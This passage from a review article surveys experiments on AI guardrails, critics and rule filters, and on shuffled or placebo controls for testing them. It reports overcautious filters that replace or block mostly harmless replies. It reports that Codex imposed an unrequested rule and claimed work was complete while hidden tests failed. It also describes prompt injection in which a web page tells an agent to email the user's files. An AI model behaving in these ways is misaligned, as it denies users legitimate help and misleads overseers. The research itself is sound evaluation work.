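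Niarchos and colleagues also varied the critic's manner from lenient to adversarial, and harsh criticism was never reliably the best. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the solver and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the critic, constructive feedback produced higher average scores than strict or adversarial feedback, but not a clearly higher pass rate. The critic's manner made no reliable difference to either DeepSeek model.

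## Rule filters that block or replace outputs, in experiments and in use

A model can ignore a critic's comments, but it can't ignore a rule filter that blocks or replaces its output. Most of these filters exist for safety, so a fair comparison with having no filter must measure both the harm they prevent and the usefulness lost.

### A tutor that must not give away the answer

An AI tutor can spoil an exercise by giving a correct answer too soon. Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, describes a filter that checks each draft reply against a rule for the current point in the lesson. One rule lets the tutor ask the student for the next step but not reveal any of the solution. If a draft breaks the rule, the filter replaces it with a fixed message.

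Kadir collected 599 drafts from Gemini 3.5 and applied each version of the filter to the same drafts, which removes the chance differences that arise when a model answers the same question twice. With the filter version hidden, three Gemini models then judged whether each reply leaked the answer and rated its quality from 1 to 2.

| Version | Drafts replaced | Leaks, most judges | Leaks, any judge | Correctness | Helpfulness |
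|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 181 | 392 | 1.950 | 1.918 |
| Strict filter | 581 | 0 | 237 | 1.624 | 1.298 |
| Hybrid filter | 505 | 14 | 248 | 1.659 | 1.383 |
| Templated hints only | – | 0 | 54 | 1.769 | 1.370 |

The strict filter removed every draft that most judges had called a leak. But at least 400 of the 581 drafts it replaced were not leaks by that standard, and at least 189 had no objection from any judge. Leaks made up about 31% of the replaced drafts and 30% of all drafts, so the filter barely distinguished leaks from acceptable replies. The simple program in the last row, which always gave a templated hint about the next sub-goal, matched or beat the strict filter on every measure without using Gemini's drafts.

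The hybrid filter applies quick coded rules first, then sends the drafts that pass to a language model, which checks for subtler disclosures. The coded rules replaced 503 drafts, and the language model rejected only 2 of the remaining 96. Kadir also ran the coded rules in a log-only mode, which flagged drafts but released them all. The results were identical to those with no filter, so the replacements accounted for both the protection and the loss of helpfulness.

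In a later test, Kadir ran 480 simulated conversations in which students tried to extract answers. A filter combining coded rules with a language model cut the number of leaks, as judged by majority vote, from 42 to 8, but it also lowered helpfulness by 0.19 points. The filter replaced 336 of 800 replies, and one replacement introduced a leak that the original conversation didn't have.

The automatic judges probably missed many leaks. Three people rated 120 pairs of filtered and unfiltered conversations, and by majority vote they found 32 leaks without the filter and 16 with it. The automatic judges caught only about 10% of the replies that most of these raters considered leaks, so the zeros in the table don't mean that no answers got through. Kadir also didn't measure learning, so a less helpful reply might still have taught the student more.

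### Rewriting text and checking actions

A filter can rewrite a failing reply instead of replacing it with a fixed message. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested this with a product their company develops, which scores replies on eight qualities, including safety, privacy and transparency. Of 4,276 replies from four models, 426 fell below the product's pass mark of 7 out of 10, and the researchers tried three ways of handling them.

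| Response to a failing reply | Reached the pass mark | Usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it unchanged | 0% | 4.70 |
| Try again without feedback | 49.1% | 4.74 |
| Rewrite with a separate safety-tuned model | 96.9% | 3.65 |
| Return feedback to the original model | 60.3% | 4.78 |

The separate model satisfied the scoring system almost every time but cut usefulness by 22.3%. GPT-5.2, which judged usefulness, had given the original replies an average of 4.70 out of 5, so the filter often rejected highly rated replies.

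Some of the rules also seem poorly matched to the replies. Almost all replies (93%) failed the transparency rule, which covers citing sources and disclosing reasoning, so the rule does little to separate good replies from bad ones. Code had the highest overall failure rate for three of the four models, perhaps because some of the criteria suit written advice better than programs. The product's own evaluator decided whether a rewrite passed, so the 96.9% figure isn't independent evidence that the replies became safer.

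When the same product checked tool calls, it had no measurable effect on task completion. Verma and colleagues gave four models 400 scenarios involving payments, health records, email, files and system administration. Checking each call before it ran cut unsafe actions from 10.6% to 7.7%, and letting the agent revise its plan after a block lowered the rate further, to 7.1%. The completion rate was 70.2% without the check, 70.8% with it and 71.3% when the agent could also revise its plan. A figure caption in the paper gives completion rates of 34% to 38%, though it also describes the rate as stable.

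These checks probably did so little harm because their false-alarm rate was low, at about 2%. The best check depended on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, checking the model's text before allowing it to act cut unsafe actions from 8.0% to 2.4%, while checking the actions cut them only to 6.8%. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, checking the actions worked better.

### Formally checked rules in customer service

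A mathematical proof can guarantee that a guard applies its rules exactly as written, but not that the rules suit the task. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for customer-service agents in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. Their guard checks every tool call and blocks any that the rules forbid. They tested it with five Qwen models on 278 tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark. All figures in the table are percentages.

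| Measure | No guard | Block only | Block with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail success (114 tasks) | 73.9 | 65.3 | 66.0 |
| Airline success (50 tasks) | 68.8 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Telecom success (114 tasks) | 73.3 | 73.0 | 75.8 |
| Success on all tasks | 72.7 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| Runs with a suspected policy breach | 9.7 | 5.6 | 6.5 |

Agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without the guard and none with it. A language model judged the suspected breaches in the last row, and some of its objections were mistaken. Blocking without feedback made the agents safer by both measures but cut retail success by 8.6 points.

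The retail rule with the most stops, 158 across the two guarded arms, allows only one modification per order, which is stricter than the benchmark's own policy. A customer who wants a new delivery address and a different item may need two. The next most frequent stops came from a rule requiring customers to confirm changes (143) and a rule on returns (65). A separate model simulated the confirmations, and its errors could also have blocked legitimate changes.

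But the number of stops doesn't show how much damage a rule did. The guard stopped agents 534 times for calling tools they had no permission to use, nearly all of them on the customer's own phone in telecom tasks. Such calls changed nothing in the unguarded runs either, and telecom success barely moved. Sankar and colleagues also classify 191 blocked calls as actions the agent had already completed. If many of the 158 retail stops were such repeats, the one-modification rule did less harm than its count suggests. It is still the most likely cause, but confirming this would require rerunning the tasks without that rule.

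The retail loss is probably not due to chance. All five models did worse in retail when the guard blocked calls without feedback. In a separate test with feedback, one model attempted 40 retail tasks four times each, and its success rate fell from 86.9% to 75.0%.

The feedback identified the broken rule and suggested a remedy, such as asking the customer to confirm. It reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, and agents later completed 9.1% of the blocked actions by meeting the missing requirement, up from 5.5%. But the success rate on retail tasks recovered by only 0.7 points. A hint can help an agent that forgot to ask for confirmation, but some tasks can't be completed even with a hint because they require a second modification that the rule forbids.

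In Sankar and colleagues' second experiment, the guard's effect on legitimate work depended on the task. They tested it in a set of simulated workplaces, where it let the agent read records but not change them. Legitimate telecom tasks rarely require changes, and success on them stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. In travel, where customers need bookings, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 64.3% to zero, but success on legitimate tasks also fell from 66.6% to zero.

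Sankar and colleagues also tested a competing guard, Progent, on the customer-service tasks. With Progent, the success rate fell from 72.7% to 66.9%, and the share of runs with a forbidden action rose from 2.0% to 2.6%. The rise could be due to chance, but Progent showed no safety benefit to offset the lost successes. The researchers counted forbidden actions using their own rules, which may have put Progent at a disadvantage.

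### Blocking compared with asking for a new plan

Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, can make a legitimate task partly unsafe. For example, a web page that an agent is summarising might contain an instruction to email the user's files to a stranger. Stopping the whole task prevents the theft, but the user gets no summary.

In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard called Tri-Guard to approve an agent's next action, tell the agent to refuse the task, or explain the problem and ask for a new plan. The table gives averages for four agents when a tool's output contained malicious instructions.

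| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 41.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 5.4% | 26.5% | 53.2% |
| Tri-Guard, the same model after training | 7.8% | 72.7% | 16.1% |

This comparison covers the three conditions needed to test the full claim, which are no guard, the untrained model as a poorly fitted guard, and Tri-Guard. The untrained guard could also ask for a new plan, but it led to far more refusals, and agents completed fewer tasks with it than with no guard. For every 100 tasks, Tri-Guard let through 2.4 more attacks than the untrained guard, but agents completed 46 more tasks. Tri-Guard is therefore the better choice unless preventing one attack is worth more than about 19 completed tasks.

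Sun and colleagues also put an existing guard, TS-Guard, into the same system. All four agents completed fewer tasks with it than without a guard. For GPT-5.1, the completion rate fell from 70.4% to 52.3%, while the attack success rate fell from 27.4% to 3.5%.

Even the untrained guard raised task completion, from 15.4% to 26.3%, when the malicious text was in the user's own request. This fits the break-even rule, because unguarded agents failed about 85% of those tasks, compared with 58% when the text was in a tool's output. Every task in these two tests contained an attack, so the tests didn't measure how often the guards would interrupt ordinary work.

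### Guards built around observed failures

In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), by Naik, Xu and colleagues, guards improved the results of all six models tested, with gains from 2.8 points for GPT-5.2 Pro to 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. For Claude Opus 4.5, the guards recovered 30 of the 151 scenarios that it had failed without them and wrongly blocked 2 of the 429 that it had passed. The recovery rate of 19.9% and disruption rate of 0.5% give a break-even failure rate of about 2%, far below Claude's actual failure rate of 26% without the guards.

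The guards fit well partly because Naik and colleagues designed them around failures they had seen agents make. One guard checks for missing or invalid details in a tool call, another for skipped required tools, and the third for irrelevant or repeated calls. Skipped tools accounted for 46% of Claude's failures in the software framework used to test the guards. When a guard sends back a correction, the agent also gets two more attempts before a permanent block.

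The benchmark also made the guards' job easier because Naik and colleagues removed scenarios that had several equally good solutions. The guards therefore rarely had to judge a valid but unexpected approach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the scenarios, powered the guards and judged the results, so any mistake it made about the right action could appear in both the guards and the scoring. Testing the guards on tasks from another source would show how well they fit tasks outside this benchmark.

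Nearly a third of the scenarios contain problems such as injected instructions, error messages or incomplete data. The reported gains combine these with ordinary scenarios, so they don't show how much the guards improved safety and how much they improved usefulness. The study also didn't repeat the unguarded run, which would have shown how many of the 30 rescues might have happened by chance.

### False alarms in everyday work

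Harmless computer commands can look dangerous out of context. In *Agent MechSuits*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the guard AGrail on individual steps taken by command-line agents. The harmless tasks included inspecting files, debugging and routine system administration. AGrail judged 80% to 85% of the steps correctly.

The paper doesn't list AGrail's false alarms separately, but its published scores imply that AGrail flagged about 32% of the acceptable steps by an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, 12% for one built on Qwen-2.5-7B and 20% to 24% for one built on Gemma-2-9B. Luo and colleagues deliberately made some harmless steps resemble attacks, so the rates could be lower in everyday use. In this test, AGrail only classified the steps, so these estimates don't show how many tasks it would have spoiled.

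Running a filter on real records can show what it would flag in a particular workplace. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, ran a guard on 1,570 archived AI drafts of replies to patients at Stanford. The guard flagged 350 drafts without local examples, and 307 when they also gave it up to five similar messages with the clinicians' replies.

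A physician then reviewed 100 of the drafts and labelled their errors. When the guard had no examples of how the clinic usually replied, only 23% of the specific errors it reported matched the physician's labels, and it found 29% of the errors the physician had identified. With the examples, those figures rose to 44% and 58%.

Clinicians had used only 132 of the 1,570 drafts. About 96% of the errors the improved guard flagged were in drafts that clinicians had discarded. Flagging those drafts would have prevented little harm to patients, though it might have saved clinicians some reading. Because Chen and colleagues worked with old messages, they couldn't measure how clinicians would have responded to the flags.

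One user's report can reveal problems that a benchmark doesn't test. Mike Loukides, who writes for the technology publisher O'Reilly, had used Claude every day for a couple of months to summarise about a dozen technology news sites. One day a cybersecurity filter on Claude Sonnet 5 blocked the task. Claude suggested that the cause was a description it had written of one site, Hacker News, because the description mentioned vulnerabilities and exploits.

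Loukides changed the wording, but the original session kept returning the same error, even when he asked Claude to save the corrected file. The task worked in a new session. According to Claude's explanation, the filter assesses the whole conversation, so the earlier text kept triggering it. That is plausible, but Claude may not have had accurate information about how the filter worked. The successful attempt used both new wording and a new session, so it doesn't show which change solved the problem.

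His experience shows that a false alarm can do more than block one answer, because he lost the use of a session and the context it contained. It can't show how often this happens, since people are more likely to write about a filter that stops their work than about one they never notice. It also can't show how many attacks the filter prevented.

AI companies can measure false alarms across far more requests than any one user makes. But a percentage reduction, such as the 55% fall in blocked requests reported for Fable 5.2, doesn't show how many harmless requests a filter still blocks. A 55% reduction could mean that the share of harmless requests blocked fell from 10% to 4.5%, or from 1% to 0.45%.

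## What shuffled and placebo guards have shown

The random rollbacks described earlier changed the timing of a guard's interruptions. Other experiments change the content, replacing it with real rules or feedback from another task (shuffled) or with text that contains nothing useful (a placebo). If the wrong content works as well as the right content, the fit of the rules can't matter much. These experiments have produced conflicting results.

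### Rule files for a coding agent

In the largest of these studies, *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), wrong rules did about as well as right ones. The researchers collected 679 rule files from GitHub, containing 25,532 usable rules. Developers put such a file in a project folder, and a coding agent reads it at the start of each session. A rule file can't block or change anything, so it isn't strictly a guard, but it contains the kind of rules that a critic or filter might apply.

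The researchers ran the agent Claude Code, with the model Claude Opus 4.6, more than 5,000 times on bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Their main comparison used 58 bugs and changed only the rule file.

| Rules in the file | Bugs fixed | Fixed only with the rules | Fixed only without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | – | – |
| Curated (hand-written good practice) | 63.8% | 14 | 6 |
| Random (three files from GitHub) | 63.8% | 12 | 4 |
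| Popular (from top-starred files) | 60.3% | 18 | 12 |
| Mismatched (for another domain) | 58.6% | 15 | 10 |
| Matched (for the same domain) | 56.9% | 11 | 7 |
| Shuffled (the popular set, sentences reordered) | 56.9% | 13 | 9 |
| Native (files that needed no format conversion) | 56.9% | 15 | 11 |

Random and curated rules both raised performance by 13.8 points. The agent fixed one more bug with mismatched rules, such as advice on building web interfaces when the task was to repair Python code, than with matched rules. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to "context priming", the idea that any structured instructions that look relevant make the model more careful, regardless of their content.

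No arm differed significantly from the arm without rules. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more, so it can't show that the rule files are equally good. The arm with curated rules fixed four more bugs than the arm with shuffled rules, and that 7-point gap could be real or due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues rely instead on all seven rule files beating no rules, which would happen 0.8% of the time if the comparisons were seven independent coin tosses. But all seven comparisons use the same run without rules, so one unlucky run would make every file look good. If rules had no effect, the run without rules would have the same chance of coming last as each of the other seven, about one in eight.

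Reordering whole sentences in the rules also leaves advice such as "run the existing tests" intact, and a random file from GitHub may contain the same advice. No arm used neutral text with no rules, so the experiment can't separate the effect of priming from the effect of ordinary good advice.

### Whether the choice of bugs produced the gain

To find bugs on which rules could make a difference, Zhang and colleagues ran the agent three times without rules on all 500 bugs and kept the 58 that it fixed once or twice. Selecting bugs this way can create a false gain. A bug that the agent nearly always fixes may get into the subset because of one unlucky run, and the agent will then seem to improve on it whatever the researchers try next.

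That bias would have favoured the rule files if the screening runs had also served as the baseline. But the reported total of 464 runs equals eight arms of 58 runs each, so the arm without rules was apparently run again after screening. Selection should then affect all eight arms equally.

Selecting these 58 bugs makes the gain look larger. Solving eight more bugs is a gain of 13.8% on the 58 but 1.6% on the full 500, assuming that rules make no difference on the other 442, as pilot runs suggested. Selection also makes the results noisier, because the agent's success on the chosen bugs varies from run to run. If the agent had a 50% chance of solving each bug, two identical arms would typically differ by about 9 points.

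The paper's other runs suggest that the 50% baseline was unusually low. In a second experiment on the same 58 bugs, the agent fixed 60.3% without rules, close to the 59.6% it averaged across the seven rule files in the first experiment. Against this second baseline, the gain from random and curated rules shrinks to two bugs, or 3.4 points. (The paper describes the 60.3% as an average of three runs, but its count of runs allows for only one.) On a smaller set of 35 bugs, the agent fixed 65.7% with 18 curated rules and between 68.6% and 74.3% without any.

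Much of the apparent gain may therefore be chance, which would leave little for priming to explain. The number of rules made no clear difference either, as success stayed between 59% and 67% from no rules to 50. The results still support the more modest claim that mismatched rules did no detectable harm. The success rate with mismatched rules was 58.6%, which is above one baseline and only one bug below the other.

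### Prohibitions and positive instructions

The paper's title comes from a further experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues removed the 18 curated rules one at a time. Success fell by more than 5 points when they removed any of three prohibitions: do not refactor unrelated code, do not add dependencies, and do not modify unrelated files. It rose by more than 5 points when they removed any of four positive instructions, such as "follow the existing code style" and "handle edge cases". Removing any of the other 11 rules made little difference.

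Zhang and colleagues suggest that a capable agent already knows how to write code, so a positive instruction gives it extra work, while a prohibition matters only when the agent is about to go wrong. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. With 35 bugs, a change of more than 5 points can come from just two bugs. The difference between the two kinds of rule is statistically significant with a cut-off of 3 or 5 points (p = 0.029) but not with one of 7 or 10. Only the rule against refactoring had a large individual effect (20 points), and that effect would not be significant after correcting for the testing of 18 rules.

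Two other results in the paper point the other way. When the researchers gave the agent one rule at a time on 17 bugs that it usually fixed, the rule against new dependencies was among the most harmful, with four failures, though the agent also failed on two of the 17 in a rerun without any rule. When they compared sets of ten rules, process instructions, such as investigating the cause of a failed test, scored 63.8% and safety rules, which are mostly prohibitions, scored 60.3%, but that gap could also be due to chance.

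### One harmful rule and a neutral file

A later experiment included the neutral text that this one lacked. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a series of tasks in small software projects with no rule file, a 278-word rule file, or a neutral file of about the same length. Averaged over the four agents, the programs passed 98.2% of hidden tests with no file, 90.9% with the rules and 97.0% with the neutral file.

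Nearly all the loss came from one agent, OpenAI's Codex CLI. It scored 99.0% with no file, 67.7% with the rules and 100% with the neutral file, so simply having a file did not cause the drop. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

The harm came from a sensible rule about repeated requests. If a connection drops during a payment, the customer's software may send the request again, and the shop should not charge twice. The rule required any such request to carry a unique key. Codex also made the programs require a key in places where the task had not asked for one, including in projects unrelated to payments. The hidden tests sent no key, so the programs rejected their requests. Codex's own tests passed, and in 11 of 36 steps it reported that the work was complete when the program failed more than half of the hidden tests.

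Dhuri considers this reading defensible because the file also included an instruction to choose the strictest interpretation of anything ambiguous. The other three agents followed another instruction in the file, which was to implement exactly what the task required. Each agent attempted each project only once per condition, so the experiment doesn't show how often Codex would make the same choice.

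The rules had little chance to help because the agents passed almost every hidden test without them. Dhuri's automatic checks also found no real coding errors, with or without the file. With so few failures to fix, a single misapplied rule was enough to make the overall result worse.

### Feedback attached to the wrong item

Unlike a rule file, which applies to every task, a critic usually comments on one answer. In *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers*, Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when such comments are applied to an answer they weren't written for. They used 102 conversations from Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and often deceive each other. GPT-3 guessed which messages were lies, and GPT-4 commented on each guess and then used the comments to revise the guesses.

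The F1 score for finding lies rose from about 22 out of 100 when GPT-4 answered alone to about 30 with the right comments, which the paper describes as a 39% improvement. The scores are low partly because lies are rare in the data. The people who received the messages scored only about 25.

The researchers then repeated the revision with GPT-4's comments randomly reassigned to other conversations. The revised answers were significantly worse than with the right comments. In a third version, the only comment was "No feedback." These answers were slightly better than GPT-3's guesses, but the difference could have been chance. Most of the gain therefore depended on comments written for that conversation, and being asked to look again explained little of it.

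One comment shows why moving the comments to other conversations would do damage. In it, GPT-4 pointed out that message 0 might be a lie, because the player had described a German fleet movement that didn't match Germany's actual orders. Attached to another conversation, the comment would call a different message a possible lie because of events that never happened there.

Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *MetaShare*, found a smaller loss with a milder shuffle. Their system improves a coding agent by repeatedly changing its software and recording whether each change helped. Later attempts receive lists of successful changes to reuse and failed ones to avoid. On 225 programming tasks, the improved agent solved 45% with accurate records, 38% with shuffled failures and 28% with no shared records.

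The shuffle swapped descriptions only among changes that had not helped. A description might appear beside the wrong score, but the advice to avoid that change was still broadly right. The shuffle mainly destroyed the information about which failures were worst, so a loss of 7 points is surprisingly large. Some of the loss may have another cause, since runs of the full system also switched to a different model partway through. With the original model used throughout, the full system scored 34%.

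The shuffled arm beat no memory by 10 points, but the scrambled failures may not have caused that lead, because the arm still had the accurate list of successes and a separate component that suggested new kinds of change. To find out whether scrambled failures are better or worse than none, Bhutani and colleagues would have needed an arm that removed only the list of failures.

### Someone else's failure, and feedback with no content

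Agents normally keep a record of their failed actions to avoid repeating them. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that this record makes small models more likely to repeat the failed actions. After a model saw a failed tool call and its error message, its probability of choosing the same call from four candidates rose from 6% to 54%, averaged over six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

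As a placebo, Gumaan showed the models a different wrong call with its own error message. In the two models tested, this lowered the log-probability of repeating the original call by 13.7 nats, removing most of a total rise of roughly 19. (A difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.) The models were therefore mainly repeating text they had just seen, not reacting to failure in general. Some of the remaining rise could also come from copying, because the placebo call shared most of its text with the original.

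Replacing the failed call with the bare note "[attempt 1 failed]" worked at least as well as replacing it with a description of the error. Removing the call helped here because it was a wrong answer for the model to copy.

An explicit instruction not to repeat failed calls had no measurable effect on the probability of repeating them. Yet the instruction raised one model's success rate from 42% to 58% when it worked through 24 tasks on its own. Gumaan offers no firm explanation. The result is consistent with priming, since the instruction helped without changing the behaviour it targets, but the gain was only four tasks.

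A similar effect appears in code repair. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) gave three small models more attempts at programming problems they had failed eight times. The study covered 290 model-problem pairs, and every arm had the same number of attempts.

| What the model received | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| The original problem only | 26 |
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and generic bullet points | 11 |
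| Its failed program and facts from running it | 26 |

The last two rows used the same template and the same number of bullet points, so the factual content seems to explain the 15 extra solutions. But models given accurate feedback did only as well as they would have with fresh attempts, and models given the placebo did much worse. İşcan urges caution about the value of the facts, because the difference reversed in a small separate sample, and in later tests two other kinds of detailed feedback did no better than a placebo.

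A guard's message can also help without giving a precise diagnosis. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested a guard that looks for suspicious tool results, such as a negative price, and adds a note that names the problem and lists tools the agent could try next. The agent can ignore the note. On a benchmark of hidden tool failures, the guard raised task completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. In separate tests, a generic caution did as well as the specific diagnosis, but a warning without the list of tools did no better than no warning.

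### Why the results conflict

A direct test of the full claim would compare a fitted guard, the same guard with its rules shuffled, and no guard on the same tasks, and would let the guard block or replace outputs. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The code-repair experiment by Tao and colleagues came close, but its poor tests came from a weaker test writer, not from shuffling the good ones. The lie-detection experiment has roughly the right conditions, but its unguarded answers came from GPT-3 and its revised ones from GPT-4, and its critic could not block anything.

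Part of the conflict may be statistical. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues used only 58 bugs, so it would probably have missed a 7-point loss like the one in *MetaShare*. Wrong content could be modestly harmful in both studies, even though random rules matched curated ones in the first and shuffled failures lowered performance by 7 points in the second.

Another possible explanation is that a model can ignore a rule file, while the lie-detection prompt included an instruction for GPT-4 to reconsider its answer in light of the comments. An agent fixing Python code doesn't need to apply a rule about web interfaces. But being able to ignore a rule offers only limited protection, because the rule that harmed Codex was also just text in a file, and Codex, unlike the other three agents, treated it as binding.

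Stronger models may be better at recognising advice that doesn't apply. Claude Opus 4.6 coped with the wrong rules, while the clearest harm from misleading content was in GPT-4 and in models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. But model strength can't be the whole explanation. Codex lost a third of its score while running GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model than GPT-4. GPT-5.6 Sol also did far worse with the skill Jin and colleagues tested, even though that skill suited a weaker model. One possible reason is that a capable model follows an unsuitable instruction more thoroughly.

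The explanation that best fits the results is that mismatched guards do more harm when they make claims about a particular item than when they give generally sensible advice. "Make minimal changes" is reasonable advice for almost any bug, so it does little harm on the wrong task. "Message 0 is a lie" is usually false when attached to another conversation. The *MetaShare* shuffle falls between the two, since its advice stayed broadly true but was no longer tied to particular results, and the loss was moderate.

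General rules are still not always safe. The rule about unique keys contained no claims about any particular program, and it would have been good advice for a payment system. It did harm because it required a specific change to the output that was wrong for those projects. Most of the mismatched rules in the larger study probably either didn't apply to the bug or required something harmless.

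## How to design a placebo or shuffled guard

A developer can find out why a guard does harm by adding experimental arms that each remove one part of it. The difference in results between the full guard and one of these arms then measures the effect of the removed part, as long as nothing else differs.

### Ten possible arms

In this table, the fitted guard is a critic whose rules suit the task, and feedback means the comments it sends to the model.

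| Arm | What it keeps | What it removes or changes | Comparison, and what it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | Model, tasks, tools and settings | The whole guard | Any guarded arm minus this one: the guard's net effect |
| Unguarded rerun | Everything in the no-guard arm | Nothing, but the model runs again | This arm against no guard: changes due to chance |
| Guard that only logs | The guard's checks and delays | Its power to act | This arm minus no guard: side effects of the software, ideally none |
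| Bare request to try again | The second attempt | All feedback | This arm minus no guard: the effect of another attempt |
| Neutral text of equal length | The second attempt, and the length and layout of the message | Any information about the draft | Real feedback minus this arm: the effect of the feedback's content |
| Random intervention at a matched rate | The number and kind of interventions | The guard's choice of moment | Guard minus this arm: the value of its timing |
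| Shuffled feedback | The full set of real comments | The link between each comment and its draft | Fitted guard minus this arm: the value of putting the right comment on the right draft |
| Rules from another domain | The critic model, and the number and style of the rules | The rules' fit to the task | Fitted guard minus this arm: the cost of the mismatch |
| Inverted rules | The rules' topics and most of their wording | Their direction ("require" becomes "forbid") | Fitted guard minus this arm: whether the model acts on what the rules say |
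| Fitted guard | Everything | Nothing | This arm minus no guard: whether the guard is worth having |

Few teams need all ten arms. Testing whether a mismatched guard's rules make outputs worse than having no guard requires only no guard, a rerun, neutral text, the mismatched rules and the fitted guard. If the guard interrupts agents partway through a task, the test also needs the random arm, because interruptions alone can make outputs worse. A filter that blocks outputs without sending feedback has no text to neutralise, so its placebo blocks the same number of outputs, but different ones.

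The logging arm takes few resources and should usually come first. It records how often the guard would have intervened, which is needed for the random arm. It can also reveal a faulty set-up, such as a guard so slow that tasks time out.

Every arm should also get the same number of attempts. In *MetaShare*, Bhutani and colleagues let the version without shared records make as many parallel proposals as the full system. That version did no better than one that made proposals one at a time, so the extra proposals did not explain the full system's lead.

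Gumaan used a design similar to the inverted arm, pairing the same failed tool call with an error message, a success message or a neutral acknowledgement. In that comparison, the presence of the call alone accounted for 83% of the copying effect described earlier.

### Why shuffled feedback needs a no-guard arm

Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, compared matched, shuffled and absent messages especially carefully. They studied systems in which one language model helps another answer a question by passing on its internal states instead of text. People can't read these messages, so the researchers tested whether the content mattered by swapping in a message about a different question. They calculated two differences in accuracy:

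system gain = right message − no message

pairing gain = right message − wrong message

In Cache-to-Cache, an existing system, messages raised accuracy on a set of science questions by 15.44 points, but the pairing gain, the advantage of the right message over one about the wrong question, was only 0.42 points. Nearly all the gain therefore came from the connection between the models, not from the messages' content. The content clearly mattered in the system that Wu and colleagues built, where the second model scored 78.04% on a test of general knowledge with the right message, 36.40% with the wrong one and 37.45% with none.

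The two gains are related:

pairing gain = system gain + (no message − wrong message)

The term in brackets is the harm done by a wrong message. When both models saw the same question, the pairing gain averaged 25.65 points, of which 24.24 was help. When each model held different evidence, the pairing gain averaged 13.49 points, but only 2.51 was help and 10.98 was harm from the wrong messages. A fitted guard can likewise beat its shuffled version by a wide margin while barely improving on having no guard.

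### Shuffling the feedback, step by step

1. **Freeze the drafts.** Run the model once on every task, save the drafts, and give every arm the same ones. Xiang and colleagues did this in their code review experiment, so differences between reviewers could not come from differences between drafts. For a guard that interrupts unfinished work, the equivalent is to branch each arm from the same saved point.
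2. **Collect all the feedback before any revision.** Let the fitted guard comment on every draft, and store the comments.
3. **Group similar comments.** Sort them by subject, length, format and severity, so that a comment moves to a draft where it looks at home. If a comment about a refund lands on a draft about bicycles, the model may simply ignore it, and the test will understate the harm that plausible bad advice can do.
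4. **Permute the comments within each group.** Shuffle with a recorded random seed, and repeat until no draft has its own comment. In all but the smallest groups, about 37% of random shuffles meet this condition, so it takes about three tries on average. Each comment then appears exactly once, whereas drawing comments at random would use some several times and others never.
5. **Search for traces of the original item.** Names, figures and task numbers can reveal that a comment belongs elsewhere, or give away an answer. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, scanned every prompt for function names, test values and task identifiers.
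6. **Check that the moved comments are wrong.** Have someone who doesn't know the results label each comment as false, irrelevant or still true for its new draft. Swap the ones that are still true, or at least report how many there are.
7. **Run all the arms in the same period, in mixed order.** The model behind a commercial service can change without notice, and an arm that runs a month later may be testing a different model.

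Step 3 sometimes requires compromises. In one test, Wu and colleagues took replacement messages from the same subject and looked for questions of exactly the same length. They found exact matches for about 3,634 of 5,632 questions and used the nearest lengths for the rest. Cutting a long comment to fit is a poor alternative, because the broken sentence gives the model a cue that something is wrong.

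A language model can also rewrite comments into a common style. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) varied the tone, layout and detail of feedback on translations while trying to preserve the score, the main problem and the main recommendation. The less detailed versions averaged 45% of the original length. The same method could make two guards' comments look alike, but someone would have to check that the rewriting hadn't changed the advice.

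Matching by severity leaves some of the guard's real information in the shuffled comments. If a team reassigns objections only among drafts that received them, a shuffled comment is wrong about the fault but often right that a fault exists. Shuffling across all the drafts scrambles that verdict too. A team that can run both versions can compare them to see how much the verdict alone matters.

### When the feedback is only a verdict

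Shuffling works badly when the guard has few possible messages. If a guard passes 90% of drafts and rejects 10%, a random shuffle leaves about 82% of the verdicts unchanged (0.9² + 0.1²). Even a careful rearrangement that keeps the same number of rejections can change at most 20% of the verdicts.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*. They tested whether a model could pick up coding skill from another model's choices between two ordinary words, such as "jacket" and "tie". They trained a student model on 5,664 such choices made by a teacher model that had been trained to code. With only two options per prompt, many shuffled choices would match the originals by chance.

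Their strictest control therefore fixed three things:

- Each word appeared exactly as often as in the teacher's choices.
- At each level of difficulty, the control departed from the original untrained model's choice as often as the teacher did.
- The control agreed with the teacher on exactly half of the prompts.

An integer-programming solver, which searches for whole-number solutions to a set of constraints, found an assignment that met all three. The student trained on the real choices solved 51.22% of coding problems, and students trained on the control solved 45.88% on average. An ordinary shuffle gave 46.19%. The stricter matching therefore hardly changed the result, but it ruled out word frequency and difficulty as explanations.

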